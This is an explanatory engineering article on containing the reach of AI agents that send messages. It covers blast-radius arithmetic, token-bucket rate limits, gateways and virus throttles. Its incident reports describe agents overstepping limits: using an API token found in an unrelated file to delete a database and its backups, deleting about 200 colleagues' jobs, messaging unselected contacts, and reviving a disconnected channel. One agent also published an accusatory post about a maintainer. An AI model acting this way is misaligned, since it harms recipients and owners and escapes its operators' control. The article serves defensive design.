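# Limiting the harm when one AI agent's error reaches many people

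## How one agent's mistake reaches many people

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools and chooses its own steps with little or no supervision. Many agents can now send email, post on social networks and message a person's contacts without anyone pressing send. A mistake by such an agent can reach hundreds or thousands of people before anybody notices. Most remedies limit what the agent can send or provide ways to stop it, and software engineers developed many of them for older kinds of automation.

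Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, experienced a small version of this problem early in 2026. At the end of January, he began experimenting with OpenClaw, a personal assistant released the previous November. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes it as open-source software that runs on top of an existing AI model. Boyd first had it email him a news digest at 5:30 each morning, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's text-messaging service. By his account, in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts as well.

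Boyd later added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he told Bloomberg, in the longer version of the story, which The Star published as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. Bloomberg's account doesn't include what set off the flood of messages, how long it lasted or how Boyd stopped it. It is therefore unclear whether the model decided to send the messages or an ordinary bug in the surrounding program sent them in a loop, and the recipients would not have been able to tell either.

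Each time the agent asked iMessage to send a text, it made a tool call, which is one request by an agent to outside software. iMessage was a channel, meaning any route by which an agent's output reaches others, including email, chat, social posts and another system's programming interface (API). The news digest also used a channel, but it went only to Boyd, so a mistake in it would affect only him, while a mistake sent through iMessage could reach everyone he knew.

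Fan-out is the spread of one output or fault to many recipients. In this case, 500-odd messages went to two people, and an unknown number went to others. Blast radius means everyone and everything a failure can affect before someone or something stops it. It is usually larger than the actual harm because it includes people the messages could have reached but didn't. For an agent with unrestricted use of iMessage, the blast radius is anyone the account can text.

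Software engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives. An anonymous wiki entry, grokdatum's *Blast Radius*, dates the borrowing to the 2010s and credits Netflix's chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. The entry is weak evidence for that history, but Netflix's engineers certainly used the phrase this way. An article from the IEEE Computer Society quotes them on the need for "guard rails to minimize blast radius" in such experiments. Ingo Averdunk, an engineer at IBM, defined it in 2024 as the extent of the impact that a bad configuration change or system failure can have. Engineers in that tradition count degraded services and failed machines as well as affected users. When an agent that sends messages makes an error, it mostly affects people, many of whom never agreed to deal with the agent. Restarting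 the system does not undo the effect of a message they have already read.

### Three routes to many people

The simplest way for an agent's mistake to reach many people is through one message with many recipients. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Shane Mac, a chief executive, found in October 2026 that his AI agent had posted his bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) names the agent as Grok Bot and traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. An agent can also reach many people by posting to the wrong accounts. In February 2026, the writer of the newsletter Founders Pack asked OpenClaw to schedule a couple of test posts for one LinkedIn profile, and the agent sent them to every LinkedIn account connected to the same API key, the code that gives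 a program access to a service. Limiting the number of messages does little against this kind of error, because the harm depends on how many people receive a message, and a single one may reach many.

One fault can also repeat across many separate messages or conversations. Matt Robb, a tech reviewer, let Muse, Meta's personal agent, deal with buyers for a used keyboard he was selling online. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a commentary on the case, Muse accepted a buyer's lower offer and sent him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived at the Toronto building with his wife and daughter, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know about the sale or the visit. He then told Muse to stop giving out his address, but when friends tested the instruction, Muse gave it out again. Robb had supplied the address as a pickup location, so Muse had a reason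 to hold it but judged badly when to disclose it. With a handful of buyers, that error harms one household and a few strangers. An agent with the same weakness that handled a thousand conversations would repeat the error a thousand times, and each conversation would look unremarkable on its own.

Repetition can be quick, too. The writer of the blog AI Weirdness received six unsolicited emails from an agent within a minute.

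In the third route, recipients pass the error on. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it under a rule against AI-written contributions. The agent published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice. It later posted an apology, though Simon Willison, a programmer who follows such cases, noted that the agent seemed to be carrying on across a whole set of other projects. Shambaugh was less worried about human readers, who might ask him what had happened, than about other AI systems. He imagined an employer's chatbot finding the post while reviewing his job application and reporting that he was a hypocrite. His worry is not evidence that any system has repeated the accusation, but this could happen with only one public page and a system that takes it at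 face value.

An agent may treat the text of a message it receives as an order, which can be worse than repeating a false statement. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer told Bloomberg that OpenClaw combines three risky properties: access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside world, and exposure to content from unvetted sources. The Star reported in the same article on Boyd that an agent with all three can take in a bad message and send out more of them.

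### What separates an agent from bulk-mail software

Companies have sent mass email by computer for decades, and have often sent it by mistake. Usually, a person draws up a list of addresses, writes one template, checks a test copy and starts the run. If the template is wrong, every copy has the same error, and the length of the list shows in advance how many people it could reach. Using an agent removes most of these ways to catch an error or judge its reach.

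An agent can choose its own recipients. Boyd's agent wrote to contacts he had not selected. In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) relies only on that user's word, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Without a fixed list, nobody can check the recipients before the run, and the agent could contact anyone its accounts allow it to reach.

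An agent also words each message differently. A program that looks for identical texts can catch a template sent out repeatedly by mistake, but it is much less useful when every message is newly written. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, describes complaints about Muse from Meta's own staff. Muse wrote to some employees about childcare they had never requested, gave others unsolicited career advice and brought up purchases that the recipients knew nothing about. One man's regular fishing-weather update included balances for two bank accounts, though he said he had never discussed banking with the agent. If a single fault produced all of these messages, comparing their wording would not reveal it. The resemblance becomes visible only when the complaints are collected in one place, as many were in an internal feedback group.

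Reuters could not establish whether Muse was leaking other people's data or making it up. Meta's spokesperson called the examples isolated incidents and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to hallucination, a model's tendency to invent things, which he said the company had already addressed. This uncertainty makes such a fault harder to contain, because a leak and an invention call for different repairs but produce messages that look the same.

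An agent running unattended may start something its owner did not expect. Scheduled mailings also go out while everyone is asleep, but they do a known thing at a known hour. OpenClaw includes a file that tells the agent when and how to connect to different applications, and *Agents Unleashed* notes that both the user and the agent can edit it. The writer of the site Boxmining moved his OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to Discord, another chat service, and believed he had disconnected the old channel. Overnight the agent tried to revive it, and every message from his girlfriend then triggered an automatic pairing request in reply. He found out in the morning. A simple auto-responder could also reply to every message by mistake, but it would not try to reopen a channel its owner thought he had closed. In the matplotlib case, someone claiming to be the agent's operator took six days to come forward,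 and said that nobody had directed it to write attacks.

Finally, an agent may lose an instruction partway through a long task. A model can hold only so much text at once, so some agents compress a long task's record into a summary, a step called compaction, which can drop a rule given at the start. Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, believes compaction explains why an OpenClaw agent that had behaved well on a small test inbox began deleting messages from her real one, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Bulk-mail software does not lose its settings this way. This is a good reason to put important limits in a gateway rather than in the agent's instructions. A gateway is software between the agent and its tools that every call must pass through and that can refuse a call. It can still enforce a rule such as "never text more than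 five people" after the agent has lost track of it.

### How many people now have such an agent

At the time of Boyd's snowstorm, personal agents were largely a hobby for people willing to install them. By the end of 2026 they were a mass-market product. Meta launched Muse on September 8, at first only in the United States. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, listed sending an email among Muse's simple tasks and explained that an agent can in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it unaided. Six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to the Associated Press (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

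The number of accounts overstates use. Meta has disclosed, as Paul also reported, that around a quarter of the people who set one up return each day, which on 10 million accounts would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data from some weeks after the launch, which put weekly users at more than 4 million, of whom more than 3 million gave the agent at least one prompt. On those figures, perhaps a million of that week's users gave Muse no prompts.

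OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, arrived in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 the company opened them to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can send emails, browse the web and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They are on by default for companies on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A Dot asks permission before sensitive actions, such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots*). Sending a message is not among Oreskovic's examples, though users can write their own rules about when a Dot must ask.

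Smaller rivals add to the total. Grok Bot, the agent in the Slack incident, had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, and the startup Instinct had more than 100,000 users, according to 董's report *个人Agent入口大战升级* on a Chinese financial news site.

None of these figures is a count of agents with permission to send messages, since some users will have connected an email account and others only a calendar. Still, the scale adds a risk that Boyd's case does not show. Boyd ran his own copy of OpenClaw, so when it failed, only his agent was affected. Millions of Muse users depend on one company's model and software, so a bad update from Meta could introduce the same fault into all their agents at once, each with its own set of contacts. Users and the vendor therefore each have to set some of the limits that matter, although Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

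Containing a failure starts with estimating the worst case, which depends mainly on how fast the agent can send messages and how long a fault would go unnoticed. That estimate determines how strict the other controls must be. A rate limit caps actions per unit of time, which slows a runaway agent enough for someone to notice it. An action budget caps the total for one task, session or recipient, which stops a slow fault that stays under the rate limit. Human approval is for single messages that have a large audience or effects nobody can undo. A canary release sends to a small share of recipients first, so that someone can notice a repeated fault while few people have received it.

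Protections against relay are meant to keep recipients, both people and machines, from spreading an error further than the agent could. A circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when a measured sign of failure crosses a threshold, even when nobody is watching. A kill switch lets a person halt the agent immediately, without its cooperation. A correction then has to reach everyone who already has the message.

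## Estimating how many people a failure could reach

The worst-case estimate is a number of people. It must be accurate enough to distinguish an agent that could bother a dozen colleagues from one that could write to every customer. Beyond that it can be rough, because an error of 20% either way rarely changes which controls make sense.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The estimate starts with a list of the channels the agent can use to reach people, such as email, text messages, workplace chat and social media. The list should also include systems that send messages as a side effect, such as a billing program that emails a receipt whenever a record changes. These are easy to forget because the agent never issues a command to send anything.

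The inventory should list each channel's credential (a password, API key or token) and everything that credential permits, which is often far more than the task needs. The API key in the Founders Pack case opened several LinkedIn accounts. The inventory should also cover credentials that nobody gave the agent but that it could find. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, of a coding agent that found an API token in a file unrelated to its work and used it to delete a live database and its backups. Compiling the inventory should therefore include searching for keys in every folder the agent can read.

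The next entry is the largest number of recipients one tool call can address. One email can list many addresses in its To, Cc and Bcc lines, and bulk-mail services accept batches in a single request.

A program that counts recipients may count an all-staff address as one, though thousands of people may read messages sent to it. An accurate estimate requires expanding each group address into its members, including those on nested lists, and rechecking it periodically because lists grow. Chat channels present the same problem, as Shane Mac's Slack leak showed.

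Finally, a failure can reach people through notifications that other software sends on the agent's behalf. A comment on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can trigger an email to everyone who follows the discussion or watches the project. In Slack, a message that tags a whole channel alerts its members, and moving a calendar event can email every invitee. The agent's log may show only one edit even though 300 people received a message. Documentation is patchy, so the surest method is to perform each kind of action once among test accounts and count the notifications that arrive.

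### From the list to a number

With the inventory done, the estimate for each channel is one line of arithmetic:

people reached = the smaller of (list size) and (sending rate × (detection time + time to stop))

List size is the number of people the agent could address through a given channel. The sending rate is the number of recipients per second, so one call with a hundred addresses counts as a hundred recipients. Detection time runs from the first faulty action until a person or an automated check detects the error, and time to stop runs from then until the last message leaves.

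Suppose a support agent can email 40,000 customers at 5 messages a second. If it takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and 5 more to stop the agent, the fault runs for 35 minutes, or 2,100 seconds. In that time the agent can send 5 × 2,100 = 10,500 messages. Since that is less than 40,000, the fault could reach 10,500 people, about a quarter of the customers.

| Change to the example | Rate × time | People reached |
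|---|---|---|
| None | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Stopping takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Noticing takes 5 minutes instead of 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The agent sends 1 message a second | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Each call carries 100 addresses | 1,050,000 | 40,000 |
| Nobody notices for 8 hours | 145,500 | 40,000 |

Each minute of delay lets the message reach another 300 people. Noticing the error takes 30 of the 35 minutes, so cutting the time to stop the agent from 5 minutes to 1 would spare only 1,200 people. The agent needs about 2 hours and 13 minutes to work through the whole list, and if noticing and stopping together take longer than that, everyone will already have the message. If each call carried a hundred addresses, the agent would finish the list in 80 seconds.

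The formula assumes that each person gets one message, but a loop can send the same person several, as may have happened with Boyd's agent. The rate × time figure is worth keeping as well, since it counts messages and is not capped at the size of the list. In the eight-hour case, 40,000 customers would receive between three and four messages each.

For an agent with several channels, the total is the sum of the estimates for each channel. This total is too high if some people appear on more than one list, but that is acceptable in a worst-case estimate. If several copies of the agent run at once, their combined sending rate is the sum of their individual rates.

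### When a missing filter selects everyone

A common programming fault makes it unsafe to use the intended audience as the list size in the formula. If the support agent means to write to the 60 customers whose payments failed, we can't assume the list size is 60.

Software usually picks recipients by filtering a larger set, such as selecting the customers whose payment failed from a list of all customers. Many systems treat a request with no filter as a request for everything. A database command to delete rows, for instance, deletes every row in the table if it has no condition. So when the step that should supply the filter returns nothing, a request meant for a few people applies to everyone in the set. The software raises no error, because a request for the whole set is valid.

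*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes a failure of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An AI agent had listed jobs on a shared computing cluster that it thought were no longer useful, and was about to delete them. One stage of its pipeline evaluated to nothing, which removed the filter, so the delete request matched every job. In 90 seconds the agent deleted about 200 jobs belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs, and Malhotra said that some may not have saved their progress. The agent was using Malhotra's own access token, so no permission check stopped it.

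In January 2025, ordinary automation with no AI agent produced the same fault on a far larger scale. Two days after deadly wildfires broke out around Los Angeles, county officials prepared an evacuation warning for people near a new one, the Kenneth Fire. They used software from a company called Genasys that marks the area to warn as a polygon on a map. A Genasys employee told CBS News that anyone inside the polygon gets an alert. This alert went to nearly 10 million people, almost the whole county.

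Officials had targeted the alert correctly, according to the congressional report that Insurance Journal (2025) covered. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), the polygon never reached the federal system that passes alerts to phone carriers. Genasys attributed this to a network disruption, and its software did not warn the operator that the polygon was missing. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of no obvious anomaly on the drafting screen. The error became apparent only once the alert was public.

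Genasys's own explanation is less certain. Its head, Richard Danforth, told stockholders in March 2025 that the polygon had somehow disappeared and the system had defaulted to the whole county. He also said the company had never been able to reproduce the error and that he didn't know whether its software was to blame, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). It may never be clear how the polygon went missing, but the default certainly turned that error into a county-wide alert, and a designer can change the default.

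Staff canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but this is unlikely to have made much difference to how many people it reached, because a broadcast reaches most of its audience almost at once. In such cases, the estimate depends only on the size of the recipient list.

Software can treat an empty selection as everyone, as happened in both of these cases, treat it as nobody, or refuse the request and report an error. If it treats the selection as nobody, people who need a warning get none, and nothing shows that the warning failed. A missed warning can be deadly. Firehouse's article, which first ran in the Los Angeles Times, noted that all 17 people then known to have died in the Eaton Fire were in an area that got no evacuation alert until nearly 3:30 a.m. (Genasys denied that technology was the cause.) Refusing the request protects people outside the intended group, and the error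 lets the sender know that those inside it have received nothing. Software must therefore reject an empty selection, and an operator who means everyone should have to choose that explicitly.

The check belongs at the last step before sending. In Los Angeles, officials made the right selection but it was lost later, so a check on the drafting screen would have found nothing wrong. For an agent, the last step is the gateway, which handles the call as it leaves. Genasys has since added a notice that tells the operator when an alert is about to go county-wide. That may be enough for a trained person, but an agent might confirm the notice and carry on, so its gateway should block the call outright.

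A strict rule about empty selections still misses a filter that loses only one of its conditions. If "customers in Ohio whose payment failed" becomes "customers in Ohio", the selection is not empty, and perhaps 1,500 people get a message meant for three. A gateway can catch this by comparing the number of recipients with an expected number and refusing the call if the gap is large. The expected number has to come from a source other than the filter, such as the person who assigned the task.

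Any of these checks could fail, so a worst-case estimate should set the list size to the number of people the agent can select. For the support agent, that number is 40,000, even on a day when it intends to write to only 60.

### Weighing the harm to each person

An estimate of how many people a failure could reach also needs some measure of severity. Sending ten thousand people the same newsletter twice wastes a few seconds of each person's time, but sending them one another's bank balances would be a disaster. Malhotra offers two tests that help in judging severity.

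His "undo test" depends on whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the impact would be if it got the action wrong. If the agent can undo the action and the damage would be acceptable, it may go ahead and leave a log entry. Otherwise, a second party has to approve it.

Malhotra works on systems that test and merge code, and his test is hard to apply to messages. No agent can unsend an email that someone has read, so applying the test literally would require approval for every email. For messages, approval therefore has to depend mostly on the question about impact. Some messages can be partly undone. An agent can delete a social post, and deleting it within a minute may keep most of the audience from seeing it. It can also cancel a mistaken calendar invitation, but the cancellation may send everyone a second notice.

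A backup makes an agent's action reversible only if the agent cannot also destroy the backup. According to Crane, the agent at PocketOS deleted both the data and its backup.

Malhotra also considers whether people would notice a failure. He lets agents take actions that fail visibly and reserves for people those that could fail unnoticed. His team's agent is allowed to turn a disabled software test back on, because a mistake would show up in red on a dashboard and a person could easily reverse it. Although turning a test off looks like just the opposite command in the software, the agent isn't allowed to do it, because every check could then stay green while a real bug moves toward the live product.

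Errors in messages also differ in how quickly people notice them. If the support agent sends customers a garbled template, puzzled replies will start to arrive within minutes. If it gives them a refund deadline that is wrong by a week, the email looks fine and most of them will believe it. This difference affects the formula's result because quiet failures take longer to detect. The 30-minute detection time in the running example might be right for the garbled template, but the wrong deadline could go unnoticed until customers began missing it, long after the agent had finished the list.

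Whether anyone notices a failure also depends on where the evidence arrives. If replies and bounces go to a mailbox nobody reads, even a failure that produces many of them will go unnoticed unless someone is watching the totals, as Malhotra's team does with its agents' combined activity.

### What US law can charge per message

Some American laws set penalties or damages for each unwanted message, so a mistake's legal cost can grow with its reach.

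The CAN-SPAM Act is the federal statute on commercial email. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 for each separate email. That amount took effect in January 2025 and still applied in July 2026, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. It would normally have risen with inflation, but the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026) records that the government canceled the 2026 adjustments.

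The maximum penalty for 10,500 emails would be about $557 million, though nobody should expect to pay that much. The FTC called its $2.95 million settlement with the security company Verkada its largest CAN-SPAM penalty, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action*. At today's maximum, the penalty for 56 emails would be slightly more than that. The act covers only messages whose main purpose is commercial, so it would cover a mistaken discount offer but probably not a wrong answer about a late delivery.

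Consumers cannot sue under CAN-SPAM, but they can under some state laws. Mon and Castello (2026) explain in *False Urgency, Real Risk* that, as of May 2026, each commercial email with a false or misleading subject line carried $500 in damages in Washington State, without proof of loss. The rule applies if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that the address belongs to a Washington resident. If 300 of the 10,500 customers lived there and the agent wrote a misleading subject line for a promotion, the exposure would be $150,000.

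The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers text messages and lets recipients sue. A plaintiff who wins under section 227(b), which restricts automatic dialing equipment, gets at least $500 per violation. Section 227(c), on do-not-call rules, allows up to $500, and a court could award as little as $1, according to Mondaq's *Reminder That Statutory Damages for a DNC Violation*. Manatt's *One Call, One Damage Award, Holds Texas Federal Court* describes a case in which a plaintiff received $500 for each of 13 calls and texts, or $6,500. The judge declined to triple the sum because the evidence did not show a willful or knowing violation.

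Courts now disagree about whether texts count as calls. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled that people cannot sue over texts under the do-not-call provision, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, had held in January that texts are calls under section 227(b). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) considers Supreme Court review likely. The July ruling leaves federal regulators' powers and state laws on texting intact, according to Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA*.

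The 1991 act, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, defines an automatic dialing system as one that uses "a random or sequential number generator". An agent that texts customers from a stored list probably falls outside that definition, and so outside the $500 minimum. The act's do-not-call provision lets people sue only if they have received more than one call from the same sender within 12 months. If an agent sent one stray marketing text to each of 10,500 people, and the company had not otherwise contacted them, none of them might have a claim. A loop that sent 500 marketing texts to one person on the do-not-call list could cost up to $250,000, at least in courts that treat texts as calls. This is another reason to estimate messages as well as people.

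### Where the estimate is weakest

The list size comes from a database and the sending rate from a log or a provider's published limit, but detection time is usually a guess. Los Angeles County noticed its error within three minutes, but its emergency center had been active for two days and its staff were watching for alerts. The Boxmining writer's agent ran overnight before he found out what it had done.

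The 30 minutes in the running example is a guess for office hours. If the fault starts at 11 p.m. and nobody reads the replies until 7 a.m., all 40,000 customers will have received the email. A safer figure is the longest stretch in an ordinary week, including weekends, when nobody would look. It often helps to calculate how long the agent needs to get through its whole list, which is 2 hours and 13 minutes here. If the agent runs unwatched for longer than that on any night, the worst case is the full list, even with a more careful guess about office hours.

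Time to stop can also be longer than it looks, because canceling a message does not remove it from queues that someone else controls. In the days after the Los Angeles error, phones kept receiving alerts although none were active. According to one message that ABC News obtained, all efforts to control the problem had failed so far. The county called these "echo" alerts, considered them separate from the original error, and passed on an early theory that they came from cell towers coming back online after losing power. According to the congressional findings, the causes were instead network overload, missing message identifiers and long alert durations. For an email agent, the equivalent is mail that the sending service has accepted but not yet delivered.

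Some harms do not grow in proportion to the number of people reached. Most of the people who got the Kenneth Fire warning by mistake had no need to act on it, and for many the direct harm was a fright. Members of Congress worried more about later alerts. In a letter to Genasys published by the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025), they warned that more people might ignore or play down those alerts, putting lives at risk. Local officials broadly agreed that the error had made later alerts less credible, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. The size of that effect is unknown. The 130-page review that the county commissioned does not mention the error, and one official said this was because the review covered two other fires.

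Harm can also rise sharply once the number of people affected passes a threshold. If 5% of 10,500 customers write back, the company has 525 extra requests to answer after switching off the agent that would normally answer them. Even a single reader can be enough to cause serious harm, as in Scott Shambaugh's worry about an employer's chatbot. Multiplying the number of people by an average harm would hide cases like his, so the estimate should separately record the worst harm one message could do to one person.

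## Limiting how fast the agent can send

The sending rate is usually the easiest number to change in the worst-case estimate. Detection time depends on whether someone is looking, but a gateway can enforce a lower sending rate at any hour. The allowance refills over time, so an agent that reaches the limit can resume sending later, and a well-chosen limit barely slows ordinary work.

### The token bucket

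A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which network engineers use to control data traffic. The gateway keeps a count of tokens for the agent, and each message uses one token. The limit depends on the bucket's capacity, b, which is the most tokens it can hold, and the rate, r, at which the gateway adds new ones.

Suppose the support agent from the running example gets a bucket with a capacity of 20 and a refill of 60 an hour, or one a minute. The gateway then works as follows:

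1. It starts with a full bucket of 20 tokens.
2. When the agent asks to send a message, the gateway looks for a token. If it finds one, it removes the token and sends the message.
3. If the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the call or holds the message until a token arrives.
4. It adds a token every minute, but stops whenever the bucket holds 20.

The agent can send at most b + rt messages in any period of length t. Each message uses one token, and the bucket holds at most b tokens when the period begins and gains at most rt during it.

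The fault in the running example lasts 35 minutes, so the agent can send 20 + 35 = 55 messages instead of 10,500. The first 20 leave within four seconds, and the rest go out one a minute. If nobody notices for eight hours, the total is 505 messages instead of 145,500. The agent would need nearly four weeks to reach all 40,000 customers. A bad guess about detection time matters much less, since an extra hour adds 60 messages rather than 18,000.

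To choose the two numbers, a company can start from the harm it would accept. The capacity is the number of people who will get a bad message before anyone could react, so it should be as small as the work allows. The refill rate is the number of additional people who will get one each hour after that. If the company could tolerate about 100 bad emails overnight, it could keep the same capacity and set the night-time refill to 10 an hour.

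The limit must also leave room for ordinary work. When the agent writes to the 60 customers whose payments failed, 20 emails leave at once and the last goes out 40 minutes later, a harmless delay for a payment reminder. But if ordinary work empties the bucket every day, staff will probably get irritated and raise the limit, or stop paying attention to it. Logs from a few normal weeks are a better basis for setting the limit than a round number.

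A fixed window is simpler than a token bucket. The gateway counts messages, refuses any after the 60th and resets the count at the start of each clock hour. The agent can therefore send 60 messages just before 11:00 and 60 more just after, which takes 24 seconds at 5 a second. With a sliding window, the gateway checks at every call how many messages the agent has sent in the previous 60 minutes, so no 60-minute period can contain more than 60. The agent can still send all 60 in the first 12 seconds.

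| How long the fault runs | Fixed window, 60 an hour | Sliding window, 60 an hour | Token bucket, capacity 20, refill 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 60 | 21 |
| 35 minutes | 120 | 60 | 55 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 hours 5 minutes | 600 | 540 | 505 |

The figures are the most messages each method could let through. Over exactly one hour, the sliding window is stricter than the bucket because the bucket allows its stored burst on top of the refill. But the bucket is far stricter in the first minute of a fast fault. The bucket also needs less storage, because the gateway records only a token count and the time of its last update, while an exact sliding window needs the time of every message in the past hour.

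Commercial services mix these methods. Nylas, which sells email accounts for AI agents, resets its daily quota at midnight UTC but measures its per-second limit over a rolling second. Each account on its free plan can send 20 emails a day, so a faulty agent could send 40 within a couple of minutes, 20 just before the reset and 20 just after.

### What the limit should count

Tool calls and messages are easy to count, but a single call or message can go to a hundred people. Google counts both total and unique recipients for Gmail. Five messages sent to the same ten addresses count as 50 total recipients but only 10 unique ones.

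The number of unique recipients is closest to what the worst-case estimate measures, but it would miss a loop that keeps messaging the same people. The 500-odd messages to Boyd and his wife would count as only two recipients. A gateway therefore also needs a limit on the number of messages.

A limit can also apply only to people the agent has not dealt with before. A support agent may exchange a dozen emails with one customer while sorting out a refund, and slowing that conversation would annoy the customer without protecting anyone. Emailing fifty new people in five minutes is much more suspicious. Existing customers should count as new if the agent has not dealt with them, since all 40,000 people in the running example are already customers of the company.

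### Williamson's virus throttle

The idea of limiting new contacts goes back to 2002, when Matthew Williamson of HP Labs proposed it in *Throttling Viruses* as a defence against worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. He noted that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently.

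Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the idea into the Linux operating system. Their program kept a "working set" of the five addresses the computer had contacted most recently. Any number of connections to those five went through immediately. Once the set was full, a connection to any other address joined a queue. Each second the program released the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same address, and put that address in the working set in place of the oldest. This is roughly a token bucket with a capacity of one and a refill of one token a second, in which only contacting an address outside the working set uses a token.

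The researchers chose one new address a second because normal use rarely exceeded it. Williamson and three colleagues reported in Virus Bulletin that they had throttled all the standard internet connections of three people for two months. Of some 82,000 connections, 97.8% went through without delay. The longest delay, five seconds, happened once, and the users noticed nothing. The trial was small, but in later tests on recorded traffic from HP's own network, the throttle also never misclassified legitimate activity as a worm.

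The queue also served as an alarm. It never held more than a few connections in normal use, so the program blocked all further connections once 100 were waiting. The researchers infected a test machine with Nimda, a real worm that tried 120 connections a second. The throttle stopped it in a quarter of a second, after one connection got out. A test worm making 20 attempts a second got five connections out in about five seconds.

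An agent's gateway can use the same alarm. In the running example, the support agent empties its bucket after four seconds and then adds 5 messages a second to the queue. After 24 seconds, 100 messages are waiting and only 20 customers have received one. If the gateway halts the agent at that point, the fault reaches 20 people instead of 55. This only works if the gateway accepts messages immediately and holds them, because an agent that waits for each email to leave before writing the next will never build up a queue.

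HP's figure for email was much lower than for other traffic. The data suggested a working set of about 20 addresses and one new address every ten minutes. At that rate, a runaway agent with a full working set would reach about four new people in 35 minutes. The figure is more than twenty years old and describes people's mail, so it is too strict for a support desk that hears from new customers all day, though it may suit a personal assistant. The approach also looks practical for text messages. *Virus throttling for instant messaging*, a 2004 study of users' buddy lists, concluded that throttling would greatly reduce the effects of malware and would be fairly easy to add at the messaging server.

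Some legitimate programs look just like worms because they contact many different machines quickly. Williamson and colleagues gave web crawlers and notification services as examples, and concluded that machines running them would be hard to throttle. An AI sales agent that writes to strangers has the same problem. A limit on new contacts strict enough to catch its mistakes would also stop its work, so its owner has to rely more on human approval and staged release.

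The throttle's effect depended on how many machines had it. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in about 20 minutes when none had the throttle, and did not spread when they all had it. When 12 had it, the worm still spread, but more slowly. One unprotected machine can go on infecting others for as long as it runs. For an agent, the equivalent is a channel that bypasses the gateway, such as a second email account whose password the agent has. The researchers also worried that a worm might switch off the throttle, so they suggested moving it off the infected machine. For email, it would run on the outgoing mail server. An agent's gateway should likewise run somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

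### What the big services allow

Email and messaging services already limit how fast their users can send, though for reasons that have little to do with any one agent's mistakes. Google limits Gmail to keep its systems healthy and its accounts safe. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets quotas on SES, its bulk-email service, to preserve the trust of the email providers that receive the mail, which helps all SES customers, according to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*. X limits sending to reduce the strain on its systems.

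Slack comes closer to protecting readers. According to its *Rate limits*, it tries to detect apps that behave like spammers, deliberately or not, and quiets them so that people can still communicate. WhatsApp's limits on businesses depend partly on the quality of each business's messages, according to Meta's *Messaging Limits*.

| Service | Main limits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, paid Workspace account | 2,000 messages and 3,000 unique recipients in 24 hours, at most 2,000 of them outside the organization | Messages and recipients |
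| Amazon SES, new account | 200 in 24 hours and 1 a second; higher limits on request | Recipients |
| Slack | About 1 message a second in each channel, with short bursts above that | Messages |
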